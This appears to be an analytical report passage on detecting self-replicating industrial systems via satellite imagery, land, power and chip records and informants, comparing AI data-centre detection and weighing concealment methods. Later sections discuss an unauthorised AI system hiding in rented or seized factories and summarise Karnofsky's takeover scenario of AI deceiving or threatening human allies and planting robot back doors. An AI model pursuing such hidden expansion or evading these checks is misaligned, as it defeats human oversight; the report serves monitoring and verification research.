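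The 10-watt figure is about right for a sunny country. In *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV*, Bolinger and Bolinger (2022) measured 736 American solar plants by outlining them on satellite images. DP Tribune gives their median results as 394 megawatt-hours per acre per year for panels that follow the sun and 447 for fixed panels, or about 11 and 13 watts per square metre.

Both results count only the land under the arrays and nearby electrical equipment. At one Nevada plant, the arrays took up 69% of the leased land. Counting all the leased land at that ratio would lower the medians to between 8 and 9 watts per square metre. Climate makes a bigger difference. A large plant in the Californian desert averages about 15 watts per square metre, and one in eastern Germany about 5. The colony would need roughly 0.7 to 2 square kilometres, depending on its location.

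| Doublings | Average power | Land at 10 watts per square metre | 10-metre pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 MW | 1 km² | 10,000 |
| 1 | 20 MW | 2 km² | 20,000 |
| 3 | 80 MW | 8 km² | 80,000 |
| 5 | 320 MW | 32 km² | 320,000 |
| 7 | 1.3 GW | 128 km² | 1.3 million |
| 10 | 10 GW | 1,024 km² | 10 million |

After ten doublings, when the colony reaches the 10-gigawatt stopping limit used earlier, it covers nearly as much land as Hong Kong. If it doubles once a year, it would add almost a hectare between Sentinel-2 passes even at the start. Anyone already watching the site would find the growth hard to miss.

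An automated search could in principle find the colony well before it reached one square kilometre. In *Global Renewables Watch*, Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recognise solar farms and wind turbines, using labels from the volunteer-made map OpenStreetMap. They ran it on a mosaic of satellite images covering the whole world in the second quarter of 2024, about 14 trillion pixels. The run found 86,410 solar installations and took 658 hours of graphics-processor time, which would cost about $2,000 at most. They also ran the model on older mosaics to date each installation to the quarter in which it first appeared.

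The search looked for solar installations larger than 10,000 square metres (1 hectare). At 10 watts per square metre, a site that size produces an average of 100 kilowatts, which would have to double more than six times to reach 10 megawatts. Even the seed for the 1980 lunar factory, which would draw 1.7 megawatts, would need 17 hectares of panels on Earth, well above the search's minimum size.

The model could still miss a colony above the limit. On test images it detected 80% of the pixels that contained solar panels, but only 20% of the installations. This is probably because most solar pixels belong to large farms, which the model finds, while most installations are small. If so, it would probably detect a colony of one square kilometre but often miss one of one hectare. About half of the installations it flagged in the test were real.

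Even a correct detection would only add one more site to a list of tens of thousands of solar farms, nearly all of them ordinary. Governments could narrow the list by tracking growth, since developers usually build a solar farm in a few phases and stop, while a colony would keep doubling. But if the colony doubled yearly, seeing three doublings would take three years. Governments could also check where the electricity goes. An ordinary solar farm has a power line leading out to its customers, while a colony would use the power on site.

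### How well outsiders can find data centres

The best-measured comparison for detecting a self-replicating industrial system is the search for AI data centres, which also use a lot of power and are built quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, maintains a public survey of them. According to its *Methodology*, three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation.

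Analysts at Epoch AI estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment, since nearly all the electricity that goes into computer chips comes out as heat. They count the cooling units and estimate the capacity of each from its type, its floor area and the number and size of its fans. Then

power used by the computers = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, at one building on Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. That almost exactly matched the figure in a permit.

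Equipment specifications suggest, however, that true cooling capacity could be half or double the model's result. Where Epoch AI had another estimate for comparison, the model's result was 77% to 118% of that estimate, though the group had tuned the model partly on those same cases. Misidentifying the type of equipment causes larger errors. When analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the calculation gave 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

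In November 2025 the survey covered an estimated 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 3 December 2026 the estimate was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* listed 75 sites in August 2026, and Epoch AI now lists 96, whose computers can draw a combined 15.1 gigawatts.

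Epoch AI usually learns of a site from a company announcement, a news story or somebody else's database, and only then looks for it in satellite images, so that 46% doesn't measure how well a search by satellite alone would work. For example, after the *New York Times* reported that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's analysts searched images of the county, noticed a large patch of cleared ground, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon data centre in Indiana. A group that avoided publicity would be much harder to find this way. The survey also concentrates on the largest sites and leaves out many below 100 megawatts.

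The Federation of American Scientists also thinks optical images are poorly suited to finding unknown data centres, because the buildings can look too generic. The images are better for checking claims about a known site. In April 2025, Khazna, an Emirati data-centre company, announced that the steel structures of its new centre in Ajman were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the metal frame was only nearing completion in August.

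A satellite photographed the start of the project in May 2024, five months before Khazna announced it. The image showed two fenced construction yards and some white storage units, but nobody could have known from it alone that a data centre was coming.

### Where detection of data centres breaks down

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask how small a data centre must be for outsiders to be unable to find it. Their main evidence is an image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It found every data centre in his sample that drew more than 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

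Four sites are too few to establish a firm threshold. A method that found half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about once in 16 tries. Since the largest missed site drew 3.2 megawatts, the classifier's limit could be anywhere between that and 10 megawatts. A worldwide search would also produce false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, it would produce 10,000 of them in a search of ten million buildings.

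Koopmanschap and Barten support the threshold by pointing to cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt data centre, with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. Its computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A row of towers beside such a small building is therefore unusual.

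A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents doesn't need cooling towers, because air-cooled chillers can handle its one-megawatt load. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same kind of chiller. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container and is cooled by units similar to those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

| H100-equivalents | Power | If nobody is hiding it | If the builder is hiding it |
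|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but not impossible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable, mainly by satellite | May escape detection |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Much harder, because it resembles ordinary buildings | Harder still |
| 100 | 100 kW | No distinctive sign from outside | No distinctive sign from outside |

Other sensors have trouble with small sites for similar reasons. A 10-megawatt load that never varies stands out in a utility's records, but smelters, paper mills and bitcoin mines can look the same. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. At 100 kilowatts, a data centre is hard to distinguish from millions of ordinary American businesses. If the builder generates its own electricity, the utility has no record of the load.

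Intercepting communications may not help much either, because the distinctive traffic from training an AI model stays on the chip cluster's internal network. Sensors on the ground can pick up vibration from fans and compressors, but somebody has to place them near the site, so they are useful only for confirming a suspicion and can't be used to search a whole country.

Combining methods makes detection more likely, because a building that looks normal from above may still draw an abnormal amount of power. Koopmanschap and Barten write that sales records that trace chips to their owners also limit how large a hidden cluster could be.

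The study lists several weaknesses in its analysis. The 10,000 figure rests on a single piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The effect of deliberate concealment is very uncertain. The study also leaves out legal and commercial obstacles, disputes over sovereignty, and what governments would do after finding something.

### What carries over to factories

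Some of these results should hold for any large project. Earthworks and new buildings look much the same whatever the buildings will contain, so satellites can follow the construction of a robot factory as well as they followed Ajman. Large sites will be easier to find than small ones, and a tip from another source will make the search much easier.

The 10-megawatt threshold does not apply to factories. It is roughly the size at which a data centre needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building, and factories have no equivalent point. They also lose heat through chimneys, furnace walls and cooling metal, so an analyst could learn little about their power use by counting fans.

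A factory is also likely to be harder to recognise than a data centre. According to *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), standard building designs and campus layouts make it possible to confirm the largest data centres from images. Analysts would have no known design to compare a self-replicating industrial system with. Even data centres may be hard to tell from other industrial buildings by satellite, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

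A robot colony might look like a mine with a solar farm and some sheds next to it, as many remote mines already do. Automation would not distinguish it either, since the dark factory in Shenyang presumably looks like any other machine-tool plant from above. The colony's most distinctive activity, making more of its own machinery, could happen entirely indoors.

Analysts would have to look for several signs that are ordinary on their own but odd in combination. For example, the power supply, the mining pits and the factory floor might all keep expanding together, while few trucks brought in machinery and few products left. Analysts would need repeated, detailed images of the same place to see this, so somebody would have to suspect the site already. The method also works only for a system with fairly high closure, because a colony that imports most of its parts, like Feynman's machine shop,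 would have the deliveries of a normal factory.

A system's energy source may affect its visibility more than its size does. In a satellite image with 10-metre pixels, the solar colony fills 10,000 pixels, while a 2,000-square-metre building using the same amount of power fills 20. That is a factor of 500, or about nine doublings. Factories are usually less compact than data centres, so the real gap would probably be smaller. But a project that buys power from the grid could grow for years before it took up as much land as a small solar colony.

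For a licensed company, satellites are mainly useful for checking what it has told the authorities. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Elon Musk's company xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, but photographs taken from an aircraft showed 35. After residents complained, xAI began to remove the extra turbines. If a company expanded its factories beyond what it had declared, its government could find out in the same way and send an inspector to look inside.

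A foreign government watching a state project has images of it but usually cannot inspect it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers satellite and infrared images of hidden data centres especially useful in combination with inspections of suspect sites, so the lack of inspections is a serious handicap. The government may know the exact size of every building and still have to guess whether they belong to a self-replicating system or to an ordinary industrial park.

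A secret group poses the opposite problem, because the host government could search any building but would first have to find the right one among millions. Such a group would do better to rent an existing factory with a grid connection than to build a large solar field, since renting would leave no new construction for a satellite to see.

An AI system acting without authority could use several rented buildings in the same way, each too small to attract attention. If it took over a company's plant instead, images from before and after the takeover could look the same.

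## What would records, suppliers and workers reveal?

A rented factory may look the same from above whoever occupies it, but the tenant still has to sign a lease, arrange a power supply, and order and pay for machines. Each step leaves a record, often before any equipment arrives, so a government could learn a good deal about a self-replicating industrial system without looking at the site. But dozens of offices and companies hold these records, and they keep them to collect taxes, send bills or limit pollution rather than to find factories that copy themselves.

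### Who holds the records

The table describes practice in the United States. Other countries differ in the details.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What they check for | When they learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land purchases | County land registries | Ownership and tax | Usually within weeks of the sale |
| Building and emissions permits | Local planning offices and state environmental agencies | Safety, zoning, pollution | Before construction; a large polluter's permit can take a year |
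| Grid connections and electricity use | Utilities and their regulators | Grid capacity, billing | Months or years before the power flows, then hourly from the meter |
| Imports and exports | Customs agencies | Duties, banned goods, export controls | At the border; public statistics follow a month or two later |
| Suspicious payments | Banks, then the Treasury's financial-crime office | Money laundering, fraud, sanctions | Within 30 days of a bank noticing, or 60 if it has no suspect |
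| Machinery orders | Manufacturers and dealers | Payment; export controls if the goods go abroad | Suppliers know at once, but file no routine report on domestic sales |
| Private messages | Phone and internet companies, intelligence agencies | Crimes or threats by known targets | Within hours, once somebody is a target |
| What workers know | The workers themselves | Nothing in particular | Whenever somebody decides to talk |

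A project that is hard to see from space may leave more records than one that is easy to see. A project inside a rented factory needs a grid connection, and the utility has to know how much power to supply. A desert colony that runs on its own solar panels has no utility and needs no emissions permit for the panels. It would also be missing from the federal government's yearly survey of power plants of one megawatt or more, which covers only plants connected to the grid.

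Some of the other records reveal less than they appear to. A land registry names the buyer, but the buyer can be a shell company set up for that one purchase. In March 2025 the US Treasury stopped requiring American companies to report who ultimately owns them. Banks report payments that look like crime, but a well-funded company buying machine tools with its own money would give them little reason for suspicion.

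Machinery orders can give the earliest warning because builders have to place them long before delivery. A large generator takes at least a year to arrive, according to *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (Saxena, 2026). If the goods need an export licence, a government may learn the buyer's name before anything ships. In 2026 the chair of a congressional committee published licence data on American AI chips for China. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that chip companies had asked to sell 3.4 million between December 2025 and May 2026, and that officials had approved 879,868, including 75,000 from Nvidia alone for the Alibaba Group. Builders who buy from domestic suppliers don't need export licences, so their orders wouldn't appear in these records.

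A state that builds its own system controls nearly all the records in the table. Other governments can see only what crosses a border, plus whatever they can intercept or learn from people inside.

### How data-centre projects stayed quiet

A large, legal project can stay unknown to its neighbours for months while officials help to arrange it, as recent American data centres show. Near Boyce, a Louisiana town of 1,000 people, Applied Digital is building a 300-megawatt data centre on former farmland. *In Louisiana, NDAs covered up a data center deal* (Hawkins, 2026) gives a timeline from public records. The company signed non-disclosure agreements with the state's economic development agency in late 2024. Members of a local board signed theirs in January 2026, negotiated under code names such as Project Lightning, and approved the deal in April with little discussion. Residents confronted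 the board at a town hall in June, about 18 months after the first agreement. Some had heard rumours around the end of 2025 but could find nothing to confirm them, according to *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (Michigan Public, 2026).

Non-disclosure agreements are common in data-centre projects. The sociologist Eric Bonds told Hawkins that he and a colleague found them in at least 25 of the 31 projects they surveyed. In September 2026 the congressman Jamie Raskin wrote to Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle to ask what their agreements concealed, according to House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Raskin Probes Big Tech’s Use of Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2026). Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI promised during 2026 to stop using such agreements with local governments, though Saxena notes that these promises do not always cover partners and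 contractors.

A power company can hear of a site before the public does, as happened with Meta's much larger project in Richland Parish, Louisiana. *How Louisiana made the deal for a Meta data center* (2025) reports that the head of the utility Entergy Louisiana learned that Meta was looking for land in the South and pitched for the project before it was announced in December 2024. The state's utility regulator approved new power supplies for the site in August 2025.

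Even the regulator may not have known who would own the project. Meta held it through a subsidiary, Laidley LLC. Earthjustice's *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms LLC* argues that the ownership changed around the time of the vote, and probably before it. An 80% stake went to Beignet Investor LLC, a joint venture that the investment firm Blue Owl Capital had created. *Meta wants to keep Hyperion data center details protected* (Muller, 2026) reports that a year later the regulator still had to decide whether Meta could keep project records from the public.

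In both cases some officials knew about the project long before the public did, and they wanted it to go ahead. Officials would probably also welcome a company that asked for 300 megawatts to run a robot factory. The first to hear of it would think about jobs and tax revenue, and might have promised not to discuss it. Journalists and outside engineers, who are more likely to ask what the factory is for, would hear of it later. The detection lag would depend on whether anyone who knew about the factory also understood what it was for.

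### What chip sales show

AI chips are probably the easiest imported part to trace, because few companies make them and a handful of large firms buy most of them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* starts from estimates of total sales, then divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million went to China and 3.36 million to other owners. These numbers are almost certainly in H100-equivalents, the unit Epoch AI uses, so the number of physical chips would differ.

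The remainder includes chips that are not hidden. The "China" category covers every Chinese company that buys through official channels. Most of the "other" group probably belongs to known organisations that Epoch AI does not list separately, such as smaller cloud companies and national laboratories. CoreWeave, the largest of these cloud companies, has 850 megawatts of active data centres. At 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents, that is enough power for about 850,000 H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the "other" group.

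That still leaves room for a secret site. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. A 10-megawatt cluster would use only 0.3% of the chips in the "other" group. That is far too few to show up as a gap in the totals, since most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two.

The other 15.7 million have known owners but could still be misused. Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them and does not track which country they are in. A secret group or an unauthorised AI system could rent computing to run its robots without appearing in the ownership data. The cloud company would have the customer's account and payment details but might have no reason to look at them.

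The 20.2 million figure covers sales up to about the end of 2025, and the total has grown quickly since. The computing power of all AI chips sold rose 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). If it grew as much during 2026 and the untraced share stayed the same, untraced computing power would reach about 12 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. Ownership has become more concentrated, which makes tracing easier. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

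Smuggling is a better guide to how much can escape official records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. If the central estimate is right, more than half of the smuggled chips have not appeared in either. The smuggled chips could fill 66 clusters of 10 megawatts each, and they reached China while the US government was trying to control their export.

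Trade records did help to expose the smuggling, but slowly. A shipment should appear in the statistics of both the sending and receiving countries. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The comparison came out in September 2026, almost nine months after the period it covered.

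Individual shipments can look odd too. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* describes high-value consignments, identified by the American nonprofit C4ADS, with no recorded weight or freight cost and suspiciously round prices. C4ADS also investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS (2026) knew the company's name and purchases, but could say only that its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

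*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips through their supply chain instead of relying on finding secret data centres, partly because the supply chain involves so few companies. The same approach would not work for steel, motors or ordinary machine tools, which have thousands of suppliers. Chip records could show that somebody had acquired a lot of computing power, but not that the buyer was using it to run mines and factories.

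### Workers, informants and intercepted messages

People on a site can explain what the records leave out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective. Construction workers already spread news of data centres, even when officials have signed confidentiality agreements. A communications adviser to developers told Saxena that the workers tell the whole town.

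Automation would remove most of these people. Meta's Richland Parish project will support 7,500 construction jobs but only 1,000 operating jobs, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. If robots also did the building, both numbers would fall. Suppose each worker independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of reporting the project to a government. The chance of at least one report in a year is then

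1 − 0.999ⁿ

where *n* is the number of workers. It is over 99.9% for 7,500 workers, 63% for 1,000 and about 5% for 50. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an illustration, and workers are not really independent. A secret group would choose its 50 people carefully, which lowers the risk, but each of them would also know more than a typical construction worker.

A worker may also have nothing obvious to report. American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct or specific dangers, and a highly automated factory is not illegal in itself. If an unauthorised AI system hired people through a front company, they might notice only unusual orders or an absent boss.

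Intelligence officers would have a similar problem recognising what they heard. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026) draws on his experience recruiting and running human sources as a CIA case officer. He argues that officers will neither recognise the value of technical information nor report it unless headquarters has asked for it. His list of AI topics that officers should know about includes export-control evasion and loss-of-control incidents, but not automated factories.

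Sources inside a foreign state project may have unusual reasons to talk. Mulligan thinks some people who work on AI care more about its dangers than about which country wins, and would want to hear that the United States would develop it carefully. But meeting them is getting harder, because AI can search camera footage for signs of secret meetings. AI also helps dishonest sources invent plausible reports and forge photographs to support them. An agency that let people know it would pay for reports of self-replicating factories might receive many false ones.

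Intercepted messages are most useful once investigators know whom to watch. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes messages that exposed some of the smugglers' methods. Messages about a self-replicating system would mostly be routine orders and invoices, so an agency searching everyone's messages would have few distinctive words to look for.

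### Why purchases fall after the seed

The builder has to obtain the whole seed from outside, but for each copy needs to obtain only the parts the system does not make itself. The next table shows how much the builder of the hypothetical 1,000-tonne plant would have to buy for each doubling, ignoring repairs.

| Stage | Plants afterwards | Purchases at 95% closure | Purchases at 99% closure |
|---|---|---|---|
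| Seed | 1 | 1,000 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes |
| 1st doubling | 2 | 50 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| 3rd doubling | 8 | 200 tonnes | 40 tonnes |
| 5th doubling | 32 | 800 tonnes | 160 tonnes |
| 6th doubling | 64 | 1,600 tonnes | 320 tonnes |
| 8th doubling | 256 | 6,400 tonnes | 1,280 tonnes |

At 95% closure, the tonnage bought for each doubling stays below the seed's until the sixth doubling, which brings the project to 64 plants, the most that the host government in the earlier example could halt. At 99% closure, it stays below the seed's until the eighth. Spending would fall less than tonnage, because imported parts such as chips and bearings cost far more per tonne than steel frames. If imported parts made up half of a plant's value, supplying the first copy would still cost half as much as supplying the seed.

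The best time to detect the project through its purchases is therefore at the start, when it looks most like an ordinary new factory. The mix of equipment it orders might be the only unusual thing about it. Mining companies buy excavators and chipmakers buy cleanrooms, but few firms buy equipment for mining, smelting, toolmaking and robot assembly all at once. Each supplier would see only its own order, so somebody would have to combine orders from many suppliers to notice the pattern.

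Old records could still help if the first warning came from elsewhere. American importers generally have to keep their customs paperwork for five years, and banks must keep their suspicious-activity reports for the same period. If a satellite image or an informant drew attention to a site three years after it opened, investigators could use these records to trace the seed's machines and work out what the plant could make. That might take weeks, whereas watching from outside for another doubling could take a year.

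## Could such a project be hidden?

Satellites and purchase records work best against builders who don't try to avoid them. If a builder does try to avoid detection, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden data centres even at 100,000 H100-equivalents. Unlike a data centre, which can stay the same size once it is finished, a self-replicating industrial system has to stay hidden while it doubles, so a disguise that works at 10 megawatts must also work at 20, 40 and 80.

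### What hiding costs the builder

Most ways of hiding a self-replicating industrial system slow its growth. An underground factory needs a new cavern for every new hall, and a factory disguised as a maker of other goods has to spend part of its capacity making them. Concealment helps the builder only if it hides enough doublings of the system's size to make up for the delay.

The project in the response-window table doubles every year. It becomes visible at 10 megawatts and passes the stopping limit at 10 gigawatts, ten doublings later. Suppose a disguise hides it until it reaches 80 megawatts but lengthens its doubling time to 18 months. The disguise hides three of the ten doublings, and the remaining seven take 10.5 years, so the government has slightly more time than the original ten years. Hiding three doublings leaves the government with less time only if the disguise lengthens the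 doubling time by less than 43% (10 ÷ 7 = 1.43).

This assumes that the project stays in disguise after somebody finds it. If it could go back to doubling every year, the government would have only seven years.

| Method | What it conceals | What still shows | Cost in growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| False purpose | What the site is for | Buildings, power use, purchases | Capacity spent on the cover business |
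| Many small sites | The size of the whole project | Traffic between sites; more leases, suppliers and people | Duplicate equipment and inefficient small plants |
| Underground | Buildings and machines | Excavated rock, entrances, warm air, power supply | Digging before every expansion |
| Under water | Computers and most of their heat | Shipyards, cable ships, repair visits | Sealed hulls and very difficult repairs |
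| In orbit | What the machines are doing | Launches, reflected sunlight, heat | Launching every part from Earth, at least at first |
| On the Moon | Details that only a visit would reveal | Launches, landings, disturbed ground | Two weeks of darkness a month; early parts from Earth |

### A false purpose

An ordinary industrial building is probably the easiest place to hide such a project. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) mainly studies data centres on the seabed, but concludes that disguising one as a normal industrial site would be easier than hiding it underwater. Equipment can arrive in ordinary shipments, and staff can come and go without attracting attention. A robot factory would need even less disguise, because it is already an industrial building.

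Epoch AI acknowledges on its website, as quoted by 404 Media, that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it or how much they use it.

A cover business can slow a plant's growth. If the plant could double every year by reinvesting everything it makes, but has to sell half its output to look normal, it will double only every two years. The cover also has to grow with the plant. A supposed pump factory that sells $10 million of pumps a year would have to sell $640 million after six doublings, or somebody might ask what the new halls are for. But sales also help pay for imported parts, so a company with a real product may lose little growth.

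*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests borrowing a practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks nuclear sites against their declared designs. In a data centre, inspectors would look for hidden rooms. In a factory, they could also compare what its machine tools could make with the products leaving the gate. But they would need a right to enter, which a foreign government usually lacks.

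### Property that people appear to own

The false purpose could also deceive the people who own the site. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems trying to overpower humanity would need an "AI headquarters", a safe place to run servers and build robots or weapons. They could recruit human allies through deception, threats or genuine promises. These allies would buy the land and rent the computers in their own names, so the authorities would see a site with a lawful human owner and might miss the danger.

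Karnofsky assumes only human-level AI, not AI that is much cleverer than people. He also assumes that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ computing operations per second, and that training the first one takes 10³⁰ operations in total. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or several hundred million copies for a year each. These copies could earn money, for example by trading, and use it to buy more property. They might split up among many headquarters, some underground.

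The argument holds up well for computers. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, enough to run ten of Karnofsky's AIs. A 10-megawatt data centre could therefore run up to about 100,000 of these AIs, and one company with a plausible business could rent a building large enough to house it.

Factories are harder to hide, because AI workers still need steel, electricity and machines. At 10 gigawatts, the system would need either about 1,000 square kilometres of solar panels or a grid connection that a utility would have to plan for. Human owners can hide who controls a site, but not how big it is. Karnofsky's argument is therefore strongest for the first few doublings, when the site could still pass for a normal business.

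Two other parts of Karnofsky's argument do not depend on hiding an industrial project. The AIs he describes could attack with biological weapons or by breaking into computer systems, neither of which requires an industrial system. They could also help people manufacture large numbers of robots with hidden back doors, and take control later. In that case companies would build the factories openly, for their own reasons, and the AIs would have to hide only their plan. Land and power records would look normal because they would be accurate.

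Karnofsky expects that people would see some warning signs, but doubts these would be enough. He compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

### Many small sites

Splitting a project across many buildings can keep each one below the detection threshold. Epoch AI told 404 Media that the many data centres smaller than 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing power.

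The number of sites has to grow with the project. At one megawatt per site, a project needs 10,000 sites to reach 10 gigawatts. If an inspector has a 1% chance each year of recognising any given site, the chance of at least one discovery in a year is about 10% with 10 sites, 55% with 80 and over 99% with 640. One discovery could lead inspectors to many more, because the sites have to send each other parts.

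Small sites also grow less efficiently. Each needs its own crane, power connection and spare parts, and steelmaking works badly at small scale. A secret group could buy steel and castings instead, but it would then depend on suppliers for longer. Splitting up suits AI software much better, since its copies can work together over the internet.

### Underground

A cavern hides machines from satellites, but digging one produces a lot of rock. A hall of 2,000 square metres with a five-metre ceiling requires removing 10,000 cubic metres, or about 27,000 tonnes. A system that doubled ten times would have to remove about a thousand times as much.

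The heat also has to leave the site. To remove 10 megawatts using air that warms by 10°C, fans would have to move about 830 cubic metres per second. The site could heat water instead, but it would then have to discharge the warm water. Solar panels would have to stay on the surface, so a fully buried system would need a power line, fuel deliveries or a reactor.

Governments already have geophysical sensors that can detect underground construction, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes using them to look for buried data centres. But finding a tunnel doesn't show what it is for. Teague and colleagues point out that a builder could pass off the digging as mining or civil engineering. A self-replicating system might actually include a mine, since its factory needs ore.

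Teague and colleagues consider underground sites easier to hide than underwater ones, mainly because people can still reach the hardware to repair it. They don't estimate how much slower an underground site would grow. A state is the most likely builder because it controls the permits and can close off the surrounding land.

### Under water

Teague and colleagues ask whether a state could evade an AI treaty by putting AI chips equivalent to 100,000 Nvidia H100s on the seabed. Companies have put much smaller data centres underwater. Microsoft kept a steel capsule of 864 servers off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. The capsule drew 240 kilowatts, and its servers failed at about one-eighth the rate of servers on land. Microsoft formally ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial data centres in underwater capsules off Hainan.

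The cluster in the study would draw 150 to 200 megawatts. At 2 megawatts per capsule, which is more than anyone has verifiably achieved under water, it would need 75 to 100 capsules covering 1.7 to 9 hectares. Power and cooling would be manageable, since submarine cables already carry gigawatts and cold seawater would absorb the heat.

Repairs would be the main obstacle. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half-hour. Technicians often fix such faults by cleaning or reseating a connector, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule. A state could install a lot of spare hardware instead, but that would cost money and cause delay.

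Once the cluster was running, outsiders would have trouble finding it by its heat. In most coastal waters, currents would spread the warmth until the change at the surface was smaller than natural variation, which is about 0.3 to 0.5°C even in stable seas. But Teague and colleagues estimate a rise of 0.7°C in calm water, or 2.4°C in summer, when the warm surface layer mixes less with the water below. Satellites have tracked warm water up to 100 kilometres from a South Korean nuclear plant, but that plant is about 30 times as powerful as the cluster and releases its water at the surface.

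Sound is slightly more useful. The transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, depending on the local grid, and a floating microphone might pick this up from 5 to 20 kilometres away. A microphone that close would probably be inside the host country's territorial waters, which extend about 22 kilometres from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so investigators would need to survey the seabed with sonar to confirm the source.

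Construction would be much easier to notice. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and making the capsules takes similar skills. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables that the cluster would need. Governments can watch the shipyards by satellite, follow the ships by their radio transponders, and use radar to find ships that have switched their transponders off.

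This approach would miss the best evidence if a state laid its cables before monitoring began or made the work look like a normal commercial job. Teague and colleagues think repair ships would probably reveal the site later. They conclude that a state could completely hide a working cluster, but that monitors would be more likely to detect it during construction or maintenance.

A self-replicating system could not use this loophole for long, because it keeps building. Each doubling would need as many new capsules and as much new cable as the system already had. Furnaces and mines are also poorly suited to sealed capsules. The seabed might hide the computers that run the system, but data centres make up only 0.5% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, and the other industries would still be on land.

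### In orbit

Companies are planning data centres in orbit, where the sun shines almost all the time. Marcy (2026), in *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth*, calculated how bright a very large one would look. Sunlight in space delivers 1,361 watts per square metre, and solar panels turn about a quarter of it into electricity. Producing 5 gigawatts would take 15 square kilometres of panels, a square nearly 4 kilometres on each side.

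Marcy compared this with a recent Starlink internet satellite, which has about 105 square metres of panels. The data centre would be about 140,000 times larger and reflect that much more light. Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, where a lower number means brighter and a difference of five means a factor of 100. These satellites have magnitudes of 6 to 7.5, just too faint to see with the naked eye. The data centre would have a magnitude between −5.5 and −7, several times brighter than Venus. It would look almost as wide as the Moon and be visible for about 90 minutes after sunset and 90 minutes before sunrise.

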